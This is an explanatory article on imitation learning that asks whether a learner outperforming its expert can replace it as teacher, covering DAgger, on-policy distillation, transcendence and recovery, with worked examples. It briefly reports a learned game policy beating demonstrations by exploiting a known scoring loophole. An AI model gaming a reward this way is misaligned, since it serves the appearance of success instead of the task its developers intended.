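# Can a learner that outperforms its expert take over as the teacher, and what would that save in imitation learning?

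## What are the expert and the learner, and what would swapping them mean?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, acquires a skill by copying an expert that already has it. The expert, which supplies the examples, may be a person steering a car, a program that searches ahead in a game, a solver for scheduling problems or another neural network. The approach suits tasks where good behaviour is easy to demonstrate but hard to reward with a formula, such as robotic grasping (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*). Developers have used it for helicopters, self-driving cars and video games, and much of language model training also fits this description.

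Imitation learning normally aims only to match the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that the learner is "not in general intended to outperform the expert". Some learners do so anyway. Since every example from the expert takes someone's time or computation, it is tempting to replace the expert with such a learner as the teacher.

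### Policies, scores and roles

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, or state. Today it is usually a neural network that puts a probability on every possible action. Suppose a policy π acts for T steps and each step yields some reward r, which may be zero. The policy's score, also called its return, is its average total reward when it acts alone:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

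where E stands for the average over many runs. During those runs the policy gets into some states and never meets others. The ones it meets are its visited states, and they depend on the policy itself: a driver who hugs the kerb sees a different road from one who keeps to the middle.

In the standard set-up, the learner never observes the rewards and learns only from the expert's actions. Foster and colleagues also stress that the expert can be any policy, not necessarily the best one, so better policies may exist from the start.

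"Expert" and "learner" refer to two particular policies by their history, and these names stay fixed even when the policies change roles. The roles are "teacher", the policy currently supplying the training targets, and "pupil", the policy being trained. The expert starts as the teacher and the learner as the pupil, and a promotion makes the learner the teacher in place of the expert. Papers on language models usually use "student" instead of "pupil". Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis avoid "teacher" for imitation learning because, in their usage, an expert provides only its chosen action ("turn right"), while a teacher network provides its probabilities for all the options.

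### Behaviour cloning and the drift problem

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to imitate an expert. Somebody records the expert at work, splits the recording into pairs of state and action, and trains a network to predict the action from the state, much as one trains a classifier to label photographs. In the textbook version in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), the penalty for each pair is −log π(a|s), which is large when the policy gives the expert's action a low probability. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the penalty is the squared distance from the expert's choice. The expert is needed only for the recording, before training begins.

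The learner's own actions determine what it sees next, so it can reach situations that the expert's recordings don't cover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. from recordings of a planning program that could simulate the exact consequences of each move. The planner always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so the recordings contained no example of how to get free when standing right up against one. The learner often got stuck in that position. More recordings did not help, because they showed more early jumps. A second experiment, in which a human expert steered a kart around a floating race track, had the same problem because the training laps were all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake.

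Let ε be the chance that the learner errs in a state the expert would visit. Over T steps, the learner would make about Tε mistakes if it stayed among the expert's states. But each mistake can put it in unfamiliar territory for all the remaining steps, so the total can reach T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the first formula gives one mistake on average, while the worst case is 100 mistakes, one at every step.

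That is an upper limit, and how close a real learner comes to it depends on the domain. Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic penalty above can reduce the growth from T² to T, provided that the expert is deterministic, the network can represent the expert's policy, and the same rule applies at every time step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert (with rewards rescaled for length) did not widen as the task got longer. Robots can do much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when a simple, smooth policy copies continuous actions, even in a stable system. For discrete actions, which include the words of a language model, the growth is at most polynomial. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection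 Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of compounding errors back to Pomerleau's 1988 work, which introduced imitation learning.

### The DAgger loop, and where it sends the bill

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states the learner reaches. In its simplest form, the loop runs as follows.

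1. The expert performs the task while a program records each state and action. This is the first charge for expert work.
2. The learner trains on the recording by behaviour cloning. The expert has nothing to do.
3. The learner performs the task alone, and the program stores every state it visits, including the ones it reached by blundering. This costs no expert work either.
4. The expert goes through the stored states and gives, for each one, the action it would have taken there. Each answer is one expert query, and this charge returns in every round.
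5. The program adds the new pairs to all the old ones.
6. The learner trains again on the whole collection, and the loop goes back to step 3.

After the last round, the engineers keep the version of the learner that did best in validation. The method has a proven limit on how far the learner can fall short of the expert, and it worked well in the two games. The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, while plain cloning did not improve with more data.

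Each kart round used about 1,000 labelled states and each Mario round 5,000, so 20 rounds required about 20,000 labels from a human and 100,000 from the planner. Behaviour cloning uses a fixed number of expert labels, whereas DAgger needs another label for every new state the learner visits. Foster and colleagues point out that such access to the expert is expensive or impossible in many applications.

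Software experts also take effort to use, in the form of computation. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) uses optimisation solvers as experts in a DAgger loop and compares them on computing effort and on the quality of the resulting learners. The best learners came from a solver that considered 30 possible scenarios together before choosing. A compromise version, which solved the scenarios separately and combined the answers, produced worse learners than that solver but better ones than solvers that considered a single scenario.

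### On-policy distillation: a model as the expert

Distillation means training one neural network, the pupil, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. In ordinary distillation, the pupil trains on answers that the teacher wrote. This is behaviour cloning, so it has that method's weakness. When the pupil writes on its own, it reaches partial answers that the teacher would never have written.

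On-policy distillation carries DAgger's remedy over as well. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a widely cited account of the method, names DAgger as an inspiration. The pupil writes an answer of its own. The teacher model then processes that text in a single forward pass, which yields the probability it would have given to each of the pupil's tokens. For the token x_t at position t, the training signal is

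d_t = log p_teacher(x_t) − log p_pupil(x_t)

with both probabilities conditional on the same prompt and the same earlier tokens. A positive d_t means that the teacher rates the token as more likely than the pupil did, and the update makes the pupil more inclined to write it. A negative d_t has the opposite effect. If the pupil gave a token 20% and the teacher 60%, the signal is log 3, about +1.1. If the pupil gave it 50% and the teacher 5%, the signal is about −2.3. Averaged over the pupil's own choices, d_t equals minus the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the pupil's probabilities lie from the teacher's, which is zero only when the two agree completely.

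In a worked example from Thinking Machines, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, when the right answer was zero because the ice melts. The large teacher model, which solves the problem correctly on its own, heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. So d_t measures agreement with the teacher given the text so far, not whether an answer is true.

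On-policy distillation differs from DAgger in the feedback the teacher gives, a difference that *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) makes precise. A DAgger label supplies the action the expert would have taken, which corresponds to the forward KL divergence, averaged over the teacher's choices. On-policy distillation grades the action the pupil took, without supplying a correction when the grade is bad. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that when an update lowers a token's probability, the alternatives gain in proportion to the probability they already had, so a token that the teacher favours but the pupil almost never writes gains very little.

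Zhao and colleagues also varied the two ingredients separately, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to teach mathematics to a model with 0.6 billion. Training on the pupil's own text instead of the teacher's raised average accuracy by 1.8 points, and by 3.55 points when training covered long answers, where the pupil can drift further. Grading the pupil's tokens instead of supplying the teacher's added 2.45 points on average but made the pupil's answers less varied. DAgger's argument for training on the states the learner visits therefore applies to text too, though the effect is much milder than in the Mario game, where the learner got stuck against a wall.

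Implementations of on-policy distillation differ in how many of the teacher's probabilities they use. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the method's users and distinguishes three versions: scoring only the token the pupil wrote, comparing probabilities across the entire vocabulary, and comparing them across the pupil's few most likely tokens. All three need the teacher's probabilities, which the vendors of closed models may not release. DAgger in its original form needs only the teacher's actions, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) revives it for models that repair software over many turns. The teacher there generates its own next action at every turn, which takes more computation than scoring a finished text in one pass.

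### Three things a swap can mean

In the simplest kind of swap, the learner labels data for another pupil, which may be a smaller network, a fresh copy of the untrained learner, or a later version of the learner itself. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. One copy of a 9-billion-parameter model improved through reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward for programs that ran well, and then taught a fresh copy of the model it had started from. The improved copy learned from those rewards and had no expert to outperform, so the experiment covers a learner becoming a teacher but not a learner overtaking its expert.

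A swap can also mean that the old expert learns from the learner. This requires an expert that can be trained, which rules out a conventional planner or solver. Most distillation trains a pupil from a fixed teacher, but some systems also change the teacher. In *Switchable Online Knowledge Distillation* (2022), the two networks start from scratch together and learn from each other, because a teacher trained independently improved the pupil little. *Learning to Teach with Student Feedback* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) alternates a "course" step for the pupil with an "exam" step, after which the teacher changes in response to the pupil's results. The teacher learns how to teach this pupil, which is different from copying it. *GenDMR* (2025), which combines genetic data with brain scans, goes furthest and gives the teacher's role to whichever type of data is dominant at that point in training.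 These systems classify fixed inputs, so none of them has to handle a policy that reaches unfamiliar states.

The two policies may instead divide the role state by state, with acting and labelling assigned separately. DAgger has an optional setting in which the expert takes the controls at random, often in early rounds and rarely in later ones. Li, Qiang and colleagues do the same turn by turn with their software agents, but the expert still labels every turn, whoever acted in it. This gives the learner better states to learn from but saves no labels. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has the learner begin each attempt and the expert take over at a randomly chosen step, so the expert writes only the remainder. Dividing the role saves expert work only if the learner does some of what the expert would otherwise have to do.

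### The puzzle

Once the learner scores higher than the expert and costs less to run, buying more expert labels seems wasteful and might even make the learner worse. But the learner can't improve just by becoming its own teacher. If teacher and pupil are the same policy with the same information, p_teacher equals p_pupil at every token, so d_t is always zero and the weights don't change. DAgger stalls for the same reason, since the new labels repeat the actions the learner already takes. The swap helps only if something separates the teacher from the pupil. The pupil could be a different policy that has learned less, or the teacher could have extra information, as in the self-teaching methods Song and Zheng describe, where one copy of a model is given the worked solution and the other is given only the problem. An outside signal, such as the result of a game or a test suite, could also show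 which of the learner's own attempts are worth copying.

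## How can a learner that copies an expert end up scoring higher?

A perfect copy of an expert earns exactly the expert's score. A learner that copies a group can't beat the group's best member either if each member is equally likely to have supplied the example for any given state. It reproduces the group's average behaviour and so gets the group's average score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this for single decisions in *Transcendence*. They use "transcendence" to mean that a learner outscores every one of its sources.

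The proof supports Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's view that imitation is not designed to beat the expert. The exceptions in their survey rely on "additional mechanisms". So when a learner outscores its expert, something besides exact copying must explain the higher score. The learner may choose its actions differently, draw on several experts, skip the expert's failures, receive a reward, or have a teacher with extra information.

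### Averaging out random errors

Suppose a task has five steps, all of which must go right. At each step the expert picks the right action 70% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. It completes the task with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and so does a learner that reproduces the expert's probabilities. But a learner that always takes the expert's most frequent choice succeeds every time.

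Neural networks usually make this change through a setting called temperature, τ. The program raises each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. With a single wrong alternative, a temperature of 0.5 turns the expert's 70% into about 84%, which raises success on the whole task to 43%. As τ approaches zero, success approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues proved that, at a low enough temperature, the learner always outperforms an expert that acts optimally except for a fixed share of random choices.

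When the expert's errors are systematic, the learner scores lower than the expert. Suppose that at one of the five steps the expert picks the same wrong action 70% of the time. The expert still succeeds in about 7% of its attempts because it sometimes gets that step right, but a learner that always takes the expert's most frequent action gets the step wrong every time and never succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of online game records from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks received no rules, no view of the board and no ratings. The researchers rated each network over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Lowering the temperature raised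 the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one with noise added, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. The stronger groups' moves varied less in common positions, which is consistent with this explanation, though three groups are weak evidence of a trend. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the effect only removes errors and is no evidence that a network can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

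Averaging can greatly improve accuracy when experts' errors are independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts, each with correct beliefs about only 20% of the facts in a fictional world. A small language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so 20% was enough to make the right answer the most common one. As Abreu and colleagues point out, real non-experts often share misconceptions. The most common answer can then be wrong.

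Always picking the most likely token can also hide an error without removing it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, made teacher models end a list one item early in about 20% of their answers. Training pupils on the teacher's own choice at each token (the forward KL divergence) raised their error rate by 13 to 23 points. In one model family, however, the error did not appear when the pupil wrote only its most likely tokens. On-policy distillation with the usual reverse KL passed on almost none of the error in the same 42 training steps, though pupils in some longer runs did acquire it.

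### Combining experts with different strengths

The proof that copying a group can't beat its best member assumes that every member is equally likely to supply each example. That assumption fails when specialists supply more of the examples in their own fields. If two experts are each always right in their own field and right half the time in the other's, each scores 75% overall. But if each supplies 90% of the examples in its own field, a faithful copy of the mixture scores 95%. Abreu and colleagues proved that a copy can beat both of two experts only if each tends to supply more of the examples where it is the better one. In their simulations, a model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

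When the data don't sort themselves this way, the learner can estimate who is good at what. An early example is Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, whose method uses no rewards, only a record of who supplied each example. It models demonstrator i's choice of action a in state s as

P_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) · π(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|

Here π is the good policy the learner is looking for, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ_i(s) is demonstrator i's expertise in state s, from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for following π exactly. Training adjusts π and ρ together to fit the recorded actions as well as possible. Where a demonstrator's actions look random, ρ falls and those actions hardly affect π.

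Beliaev and colleagues placed three small grid-world tasks in a row and simulated three demonstrators, each skilled in one task and almost random in the other two. The learner's average reward was 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When the demonstrators acted well 20% of the time outside their speciality, the learner's lead shrank, with 0.86 against the best demonstrator's 0.76. At 50%, the learner scored 0.86 and the best demonstrator 0.90. The simulated mistakes were random in just the way the model assumes, which favors the method. On recordings of six people operating a robot arm, the method averaged 66.4% success across seven selections of the data, against 61.6% for the strongest cloning method, but the two tied at 78% when they used all the recordings.

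A combination can contain knowledge that no single expert had. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that required two facts, each known to a different expert. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from simple statistics. When it could write down the intermediate fact, it answered over 60% correctly.

### Keeping only the successful attempts

In the five-step task, a successful attempt contains five right actions and no wrong ones, so a learner that trains only on successes never sees a mistake. This is true even with the expert that makes the systematic error, whose successes are rarer but also contain no wrong actions. Filtering discards 83% of the first expert's attempts and 93% of the second's. It also goes beyond pure imitation, because someone or something has to judge the outcomes.

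The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes ways of turning reinforcement learning into imitation. One is to copy only the top few per cent of attempts by total reward. Another is to multiply each action's term in the training loss by its advantage, which is how much better it is to take that action and then follow a given policy than to follow the policy from that state onwards. Weighting single actions helps when an attempt mixes good and bad moves, because filtering whole attempts keeps the mistakes in any attempt that still scored well.

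Language model developers also filter their training data. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses an expert's solution only if the final answer is correct, because copying failed solutions would work against the reward for correct answers. The successful solutions can also come from the learner itself. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that training on successes alone amounts to imitation weighted by reward, and gives as examples STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, which train a model on its own filtered output. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes the same loop for robots, in which the policy makes a batch of attempts, the program adds the successful ones to its training data, and the policy trains again.

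### Adding a reward to the imitation

Filtering can only select from what somebody has already done. A reward during training also lets the learner find out what happens when it departs from the expert. Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, combines the two by maximizing

(reward term) − λ · KL(teacher ‖ pupil)

on states that the pupil visits. The reward term strengthens actions that turned out better than expected, while the second term pulls the pupil back towards the teacher, more strongly the larger λ is.

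Spigler tested whether this protects a pupil from a bad teacher by adding random noise to the weights of teacher networks trained to play games. On four Atari games, the damaged teachers kept 34% of their original score. Pupils that only imitated them reached 40% to 46%, and pupils that also used the game's reward reached 64%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the pupils with the reward also scored highest on four games with procedurally generated levels, at 71%. The pupils that only imitated scored 63% to 64% on those games, no better than the damaged teachers' 65%.

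When the teachers were undamaged, larger pupils on 11 Atari games scored 1.10 times as much as their teachers with the reward and 1.09 times as much without it, so the reward explains almost none of that gain. The reward mattered more on the generated levels, where the ratio was 1.04 with it and 0.96 without it.

### Extrapolating from the teacher's improvement

If no reward is available, a program can try to infer one, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a way to match or even exceed the expert's performance. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) infers a reward from demonstrations ranked from worse to better, then trains a policy to score as high as possible on it, beyond the best demonstration if it can. On two simulated walking robots, the policies did much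 better than the demonstrations, while two pure imitation methods usually failed to beat even the average demonstration. A successor, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), ranks the demonstrations automatically. Its policies beat the best demonstration in every task except the game Pong, though in another game they did so by using a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points.

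Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, brought reward extrapolation to on-policy distillation under the name ExOPD. Their method compares the teacher with a reference model, ideally the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning. In place of the ordinary signal d_t, each token x_t receives

d_t + (λ − 1) · [log p_teacher(x_t) − log p_reference(x_t)]

With λ = 1, this is plain distillation. With λ above 1, the pupil moves further than the teacher did in the same direction. For example, if reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of choosing an action from 20% to 40%, and there is only one alternative action, then the pupil's target at λ = 1.25 is about 46%.

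In a preliminary experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning taught a copy of itself from before that training. The pupil scored 48.0% on four mathematics benchmarks after 50 training steps, compared with the teacher's 46.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9%. With no new outside signal, the method amplifies what the teacher learned from checked answers, along with any bias in the comparison. Training could become unstable with λ as low as 1.5. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that extrapolation also amplifies a teacher's errors once the pupil has learned them.

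A November 2026 result took a different approach. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, noticed that teacher and pupil disagree 3.5 times as strongly on tokens of style, such as formatting and connecting phrases, as on mathematical tokens. Plain distillation therefore spends much of its effort on the teacher's manner of writing. Their method sets the strength of each update by how far the pupil has moved from its own pretrained version, and uses the teacher only to approve the direction. If a token's probability has risen from 10% to 30% since pretraining and the teacher would put it higher still, training reinforces it. If the teacher would put it at 15%, nothing happens. (The actual method first subtracts the average shift across tokens.)

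An 8-billion-parameter pupil trained this way averaged 76.11% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.82%. The table compares average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Teacher and pupil | Teacher | Plain distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4B to 4B, mathematics | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
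| | 4B to 4B, programming | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| | 30B to 4B, mathematics | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |
| Fang and colleagues | 30B to 8B | 73.82 | 65.74 | 76.11 |
| | 30B to 4B | 73.82 | 62.79 | 70.55 |
| | 30B to 1.7B | 73.82 | 43.15 | 53.14 |
| | 7B to 1.7B | 70.20 | 50.65 | 59.29 |
| | 4B to 1.7B | 62.03 | 42.87 | 52.64 |

The pupil beat the teacher's average in only one of Fang and colleagues' five pairings, and even there it trailed on two of the six benchmarks. Its improvement over plain distillation is a much more reliable finding, at 8 to 10 points in every pairing. Training used no task reward, so the extra skill must come from the pupil's earlier training, filtered by the teacher. This filtering is essential. When the researchers removed the teacher's approval in the 4B-to-1.7B pairing, the pupil's answers shrank to a few tokens and its score fell to zero on all six benchmarks.

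### Giving the teacher extra information

A teacher doesn't have to play better than its pupil if it has information the pupil lacks. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) applies this idea in a method called LEAP and tests it on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The pupil, Llama3-8B, first cloned demonstrations and then played by itself. For failed attempts, the teacher, GPT-4o, received the locations of the objects and rewrote the pupil's reasoning and actions. The pupil trained on these corrections, as in DAgger, and played again.

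The teacher had instructions not to reveal what it had seen. When the pupil searched one drawer after another for a cellphone that was on a desk, the teacher corrected it by saying that phones are often on desks. The pupil can use that advice in a new house, where nobody tells it where the phone is.

On unseen games, the pupil's score rose from 65.7% to 91.8%, while GPT-4o scored 65.7% without the hidden information. So the pupil outscored its teacher only when the teacher played without the answers. GPT-4o also had no training on this game and relied on general search habits. On a shopping website, the pupil won more narrowly, by 61.8 points to 58.4. On command-line tasks, where GPT-4o was already strong at 71.3%, an 8-billion-parameter pupil reached only 49.9% and a 70-billion-parameter pupil roughly matched GPT-4o at 71.8%.

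Even a weak model can teach this way. When Llama3-8B received the hidden information and corrected itself, its score on ALFWorld rose from 65.7% to 82.1% and then 91.8%, the same final result as with GPT-4o as the teacher. On the shopping site, self-teaching helped but did not overtake GPT-4o.

Choudhury and Sodhi's theory sets a limit on the benefit:

J(pupil)/T ≥ J(informed teacher)/T − H · (ε + γ)

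Here ε measures how far the teacher's actions are from any the pupil could choose based on what it sees, H is larger when mistakes are harder to recover from, and γ shrinks with more rounds of training. Giving the teacher more information raises its score but can also raise ε. In a test with five levels of disclosure, pupils scored 73% when the teacher used none of the hidden information and 91% at the middle level. Their score fell to 5% when the teacher could state outright that the kettle was on stove burner 4.

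### What remains for a second round

Averaging provides most of its benefit in the first round. If a learner always takes its most frequent action, its remaining errors are consistent, so another round of averaging can't remove them. The chess results are consistent with this: the two successful networks ended at about the same rating, and the third network, trained on players at that rating, did not surpass them. Combining experts also helps only once, because the merged learner is a single source. Further gains require new experts or facts that nobody has yet combined.

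Filtering can continue as long as the learner still varies its attempts and sometimes succeeds where it used to fail. In the five-step task, the learner already succeeds every time after one round. Expert iteration repeats the cycle with a search program that improves each new learner's choices.

Repeated extrapolation soon reaches a limit. By Yang and colleagues' formula, two rounds at λ = 1.25 with the same reference model aim at the same policy as one round at about 1.56, which is above the value that could make training unstable. With Fang and colleagues' method, as with plain distillation, the pupil would stop learning altogether if a copy of it became the teacher.

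Hidden information stays useful until the learner has absorbed what the training tasks contain. With GPT-4o as the teacher, nearly all the gain on ALFWorld came in the first round (65.7% to 91.0%), while the self-taught model needed two rounds. A reward from the task itself doesn't depend on the expert or the current teacher, so it can keep improving the learner as long as better attempts still earn higher rewards.

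## Why can the better performer be the worse teacher?

A policy's score measures only how well it acts in the states it visits. Its pupil makes different mistakes, so it reaches different states and needs good labels there too. A learner can therefore outscore the expert but give worse labels in those states, which makes it the worse teacher. Even good labels may not help a pupil that can't follow them.

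### The states behind a score

The performance difference lemma splits the score gap between two policies into contributions from single actions. It goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) and uses the advantage of an action, measured here against the expert E:

A_E(s, a) = Q_E(s, a) − V_E(s)

Q_E(s, a) is the average reward still to come if somebody takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. V_E(s) is the same average if the expert chooses the action in s as well. For a learner L and a task of T steps, the lemma is

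J(L) − J(E) = E[A_E(s₁, a₁) + A_E(s₂, a₂) + … + A_E(s_T, a_T)]

where the states and actions come from the learner's own runs. In words, the learner's lead over the expert is the sum of the expert-advantages of the learner's actions, averaged over the states the learner visits.

Ross and colleagues prove the lemma by comparing a series of runs. In the first, the expert acts throughout and earns J(E). In the second, the learner takes the first step and the expert does the rest. In each further run, the learner hands over to the expert one step later, until the learner acts throughout and earns J(L). Two neighbouring runs differ only in who acts at one step. The learner has reached the state at that step by itself, and the expert finishes both runs, so the difference in expected return is the average expert-advantage of the learner's action at that step. Adding up these differences gives the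 lemma.

Suppose a learner acts like the expert except in one situation, which it meets once in half of its runs. If its action there is worth 0.2 more than the expert's, it outscores the expert by 0.1 on average. A state that the learner never visits has no weight in the sum, so the learner's action there doesn't affect its score, however good or bad that action is. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term "off-policy states" for states that an agent could encounter but doesn't when it follows its own policy.

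A new pupil is likely to reach some of the states that a better performer has learned to avoid, and the better performer may label those states badly. Some ways of outscoring an expert make this problem worse. For instance, a learner trained only on successful attempts has few examples of how to recover from a mistake. If the cloned Mario player became the teacher, it would label the states where it got stuck with the same actions that kept it there.

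### What one wrong action can cost

With the teacher in place of the expert and the pupil in place of the learner, the lemma gives the pupil's shortfall. Let ε be the chance that the pupil departs from the teacher's action, averaged over the states the pupil visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher acts afterwards. Each of the T steps then costs at most uε on average, so

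J(pupil) ≥ J(teacher) − u · T · ε

This is the core of DAgger's guarantee, which Ross and colleagues state using costs instead of rewards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's policies meets this limit to within a constant. In their version, ε is the error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds.

The factor u depends on how well the teacher recovers. If it gets back on course within a few steps of any mistake, u stays small however long the task is. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee is no better than the T²ε of behaviour cloning. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows this range in toy problems that have one good state and a penalty for every step spent elsewhere. DAgger's loss stays within about kTε if the expert needs k steps to return to the good state, but every imitation method can lose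 as much as T²ε if the expert can't return. For a task of 100 steps with a 1% error rate, these limits are about 3 points (for k = 3) and 100 points.

Foster and colleagues call this quantity the recoverability parameter and define it for a task and an expert together. A promotion therefore changes it. The limit on the pupil's score moves from J(E) − u_E·T·ε to J(L) − u_L·T·ε, where u_E belongs to the expert and u_L to the learner. If the pupil's error rate stays the same, the learner offers the better guarantee only when

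J(L) − J(E) > (u_L − u_E) · T · ε

In the same 100-step task, with u_E = 3 and u_L = 20, the learner would have to outscore the expert by more than 17 points. A larger u also raises the number of rounds the guarantee needs, and each round needs new labels. These are worst-case limits, though, and a pupil may do much better than its guarantee, so finding out which teacher is better requires the pupils' actual scores.

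### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot has a usual route to its destination. On the route, the expert succeeds 80% of the time and the learner 90%. Neither leaves the route when it acts alone, so these are also their overall success rates. If something puts them off the route, the expert still succeeds 75% of the time, but the learner only 10%.

A new pupil slips off the route in 20% of its runs. Assume that it otherwise copies its teacher perfectly, so it has the teacher's success rate both on and off the route. Its score is then

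- with the expert as teacher: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.79
- with the learner as teacher: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74

The learner scores 10 points higher than the expert, but its pupil scores 5 points lower than the expert's pupil. A slip lowers the score of the expert's pupil by 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 and that of the learner's pupil by 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. These two losses are the values of u for this task. The learner's lead of 0.10 outweighs the extra loss of 0.75 per slip only if the pupil slips in fewer than 0.10 / 0.75, or about 13%, of its runs.

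| Pupil's slip rate | Score if taught by the expert | Score if taught by the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.795 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.58 |

No number of ordinary test runs would reveal the problem. The learner would succeed in about 90% of them and never show what it does off the route. The right choice can also change during training, since a pupil that slips 40% of the time at first may slip 5% of the time later. In this example, the expert is the better teacher at first and the learner is better towards the end. (Labels from the learner on the route and from the expert off it would give 0.87 at a slip rate of 20%.)

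The example holds the slip rate fixed, but in practice the teacher affects it. If the learner's actions were so easy to copy that its pupil slipped only 10% of the time, promoting the learner would give the higher score, 0.82 against 0.79.

### Recovery in written answers

A language model can also go off course by making a mistake early in an answer. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut off a pupil's answers to competition mathematics problems, had the teacher finish them and counted the correct final answers. A 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 61.0% of the problems from scratch, but only 28.9% when it continued from the first half of the pupil's answer and 22.4% from the first nine tenths. The pupil solves 12.5% wherever the cut falls, because finishing its own text amounts to writing a whole answer. The teacher's lead therefore shrank from 48.5 percentage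 points to 9.9. A 7-billion-parameter teacher with a different pupil dropped less, from 46.6% to 36.5%.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines why this happens, using 85 wrong answers to problems that the teacher could usually solve. As the teacher continued from longer stretches of the pupil's faulty text, the share of correct endings fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the pupil's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher often followed mistakes that it could have pointed out. When the researchers asked it to look for errors, between 73% and 81% of those it flagged were real, even where it seldom recovered.

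A teacher with a higher score isn't necessarily better at recovery. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to raise a teacher's accuracy from 57.8% to 61.6%, but its accuracy when finishing work a pupil had started rose only from 53.7% to 54.2%. Both groups also trained teachers specifically to continue a pupil's text, and those teachers produced the best pupils.

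### Information the pupil can't see

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, remark that "many legendary players end up with controversial coaching careers". They split the pupil's shortfall into two parts:

J(E) − J(pupil) = [J(E) − J(teacher)] + [J(teacher) − J(pupil)]

When the learner outscores the expert and becomes the teacher, the first bracket turns negative. This gain makes promotion attractive, but the second bracket can cancel it, for example if recovery is poor or if the pupil is unable to imitate the teacher at all.

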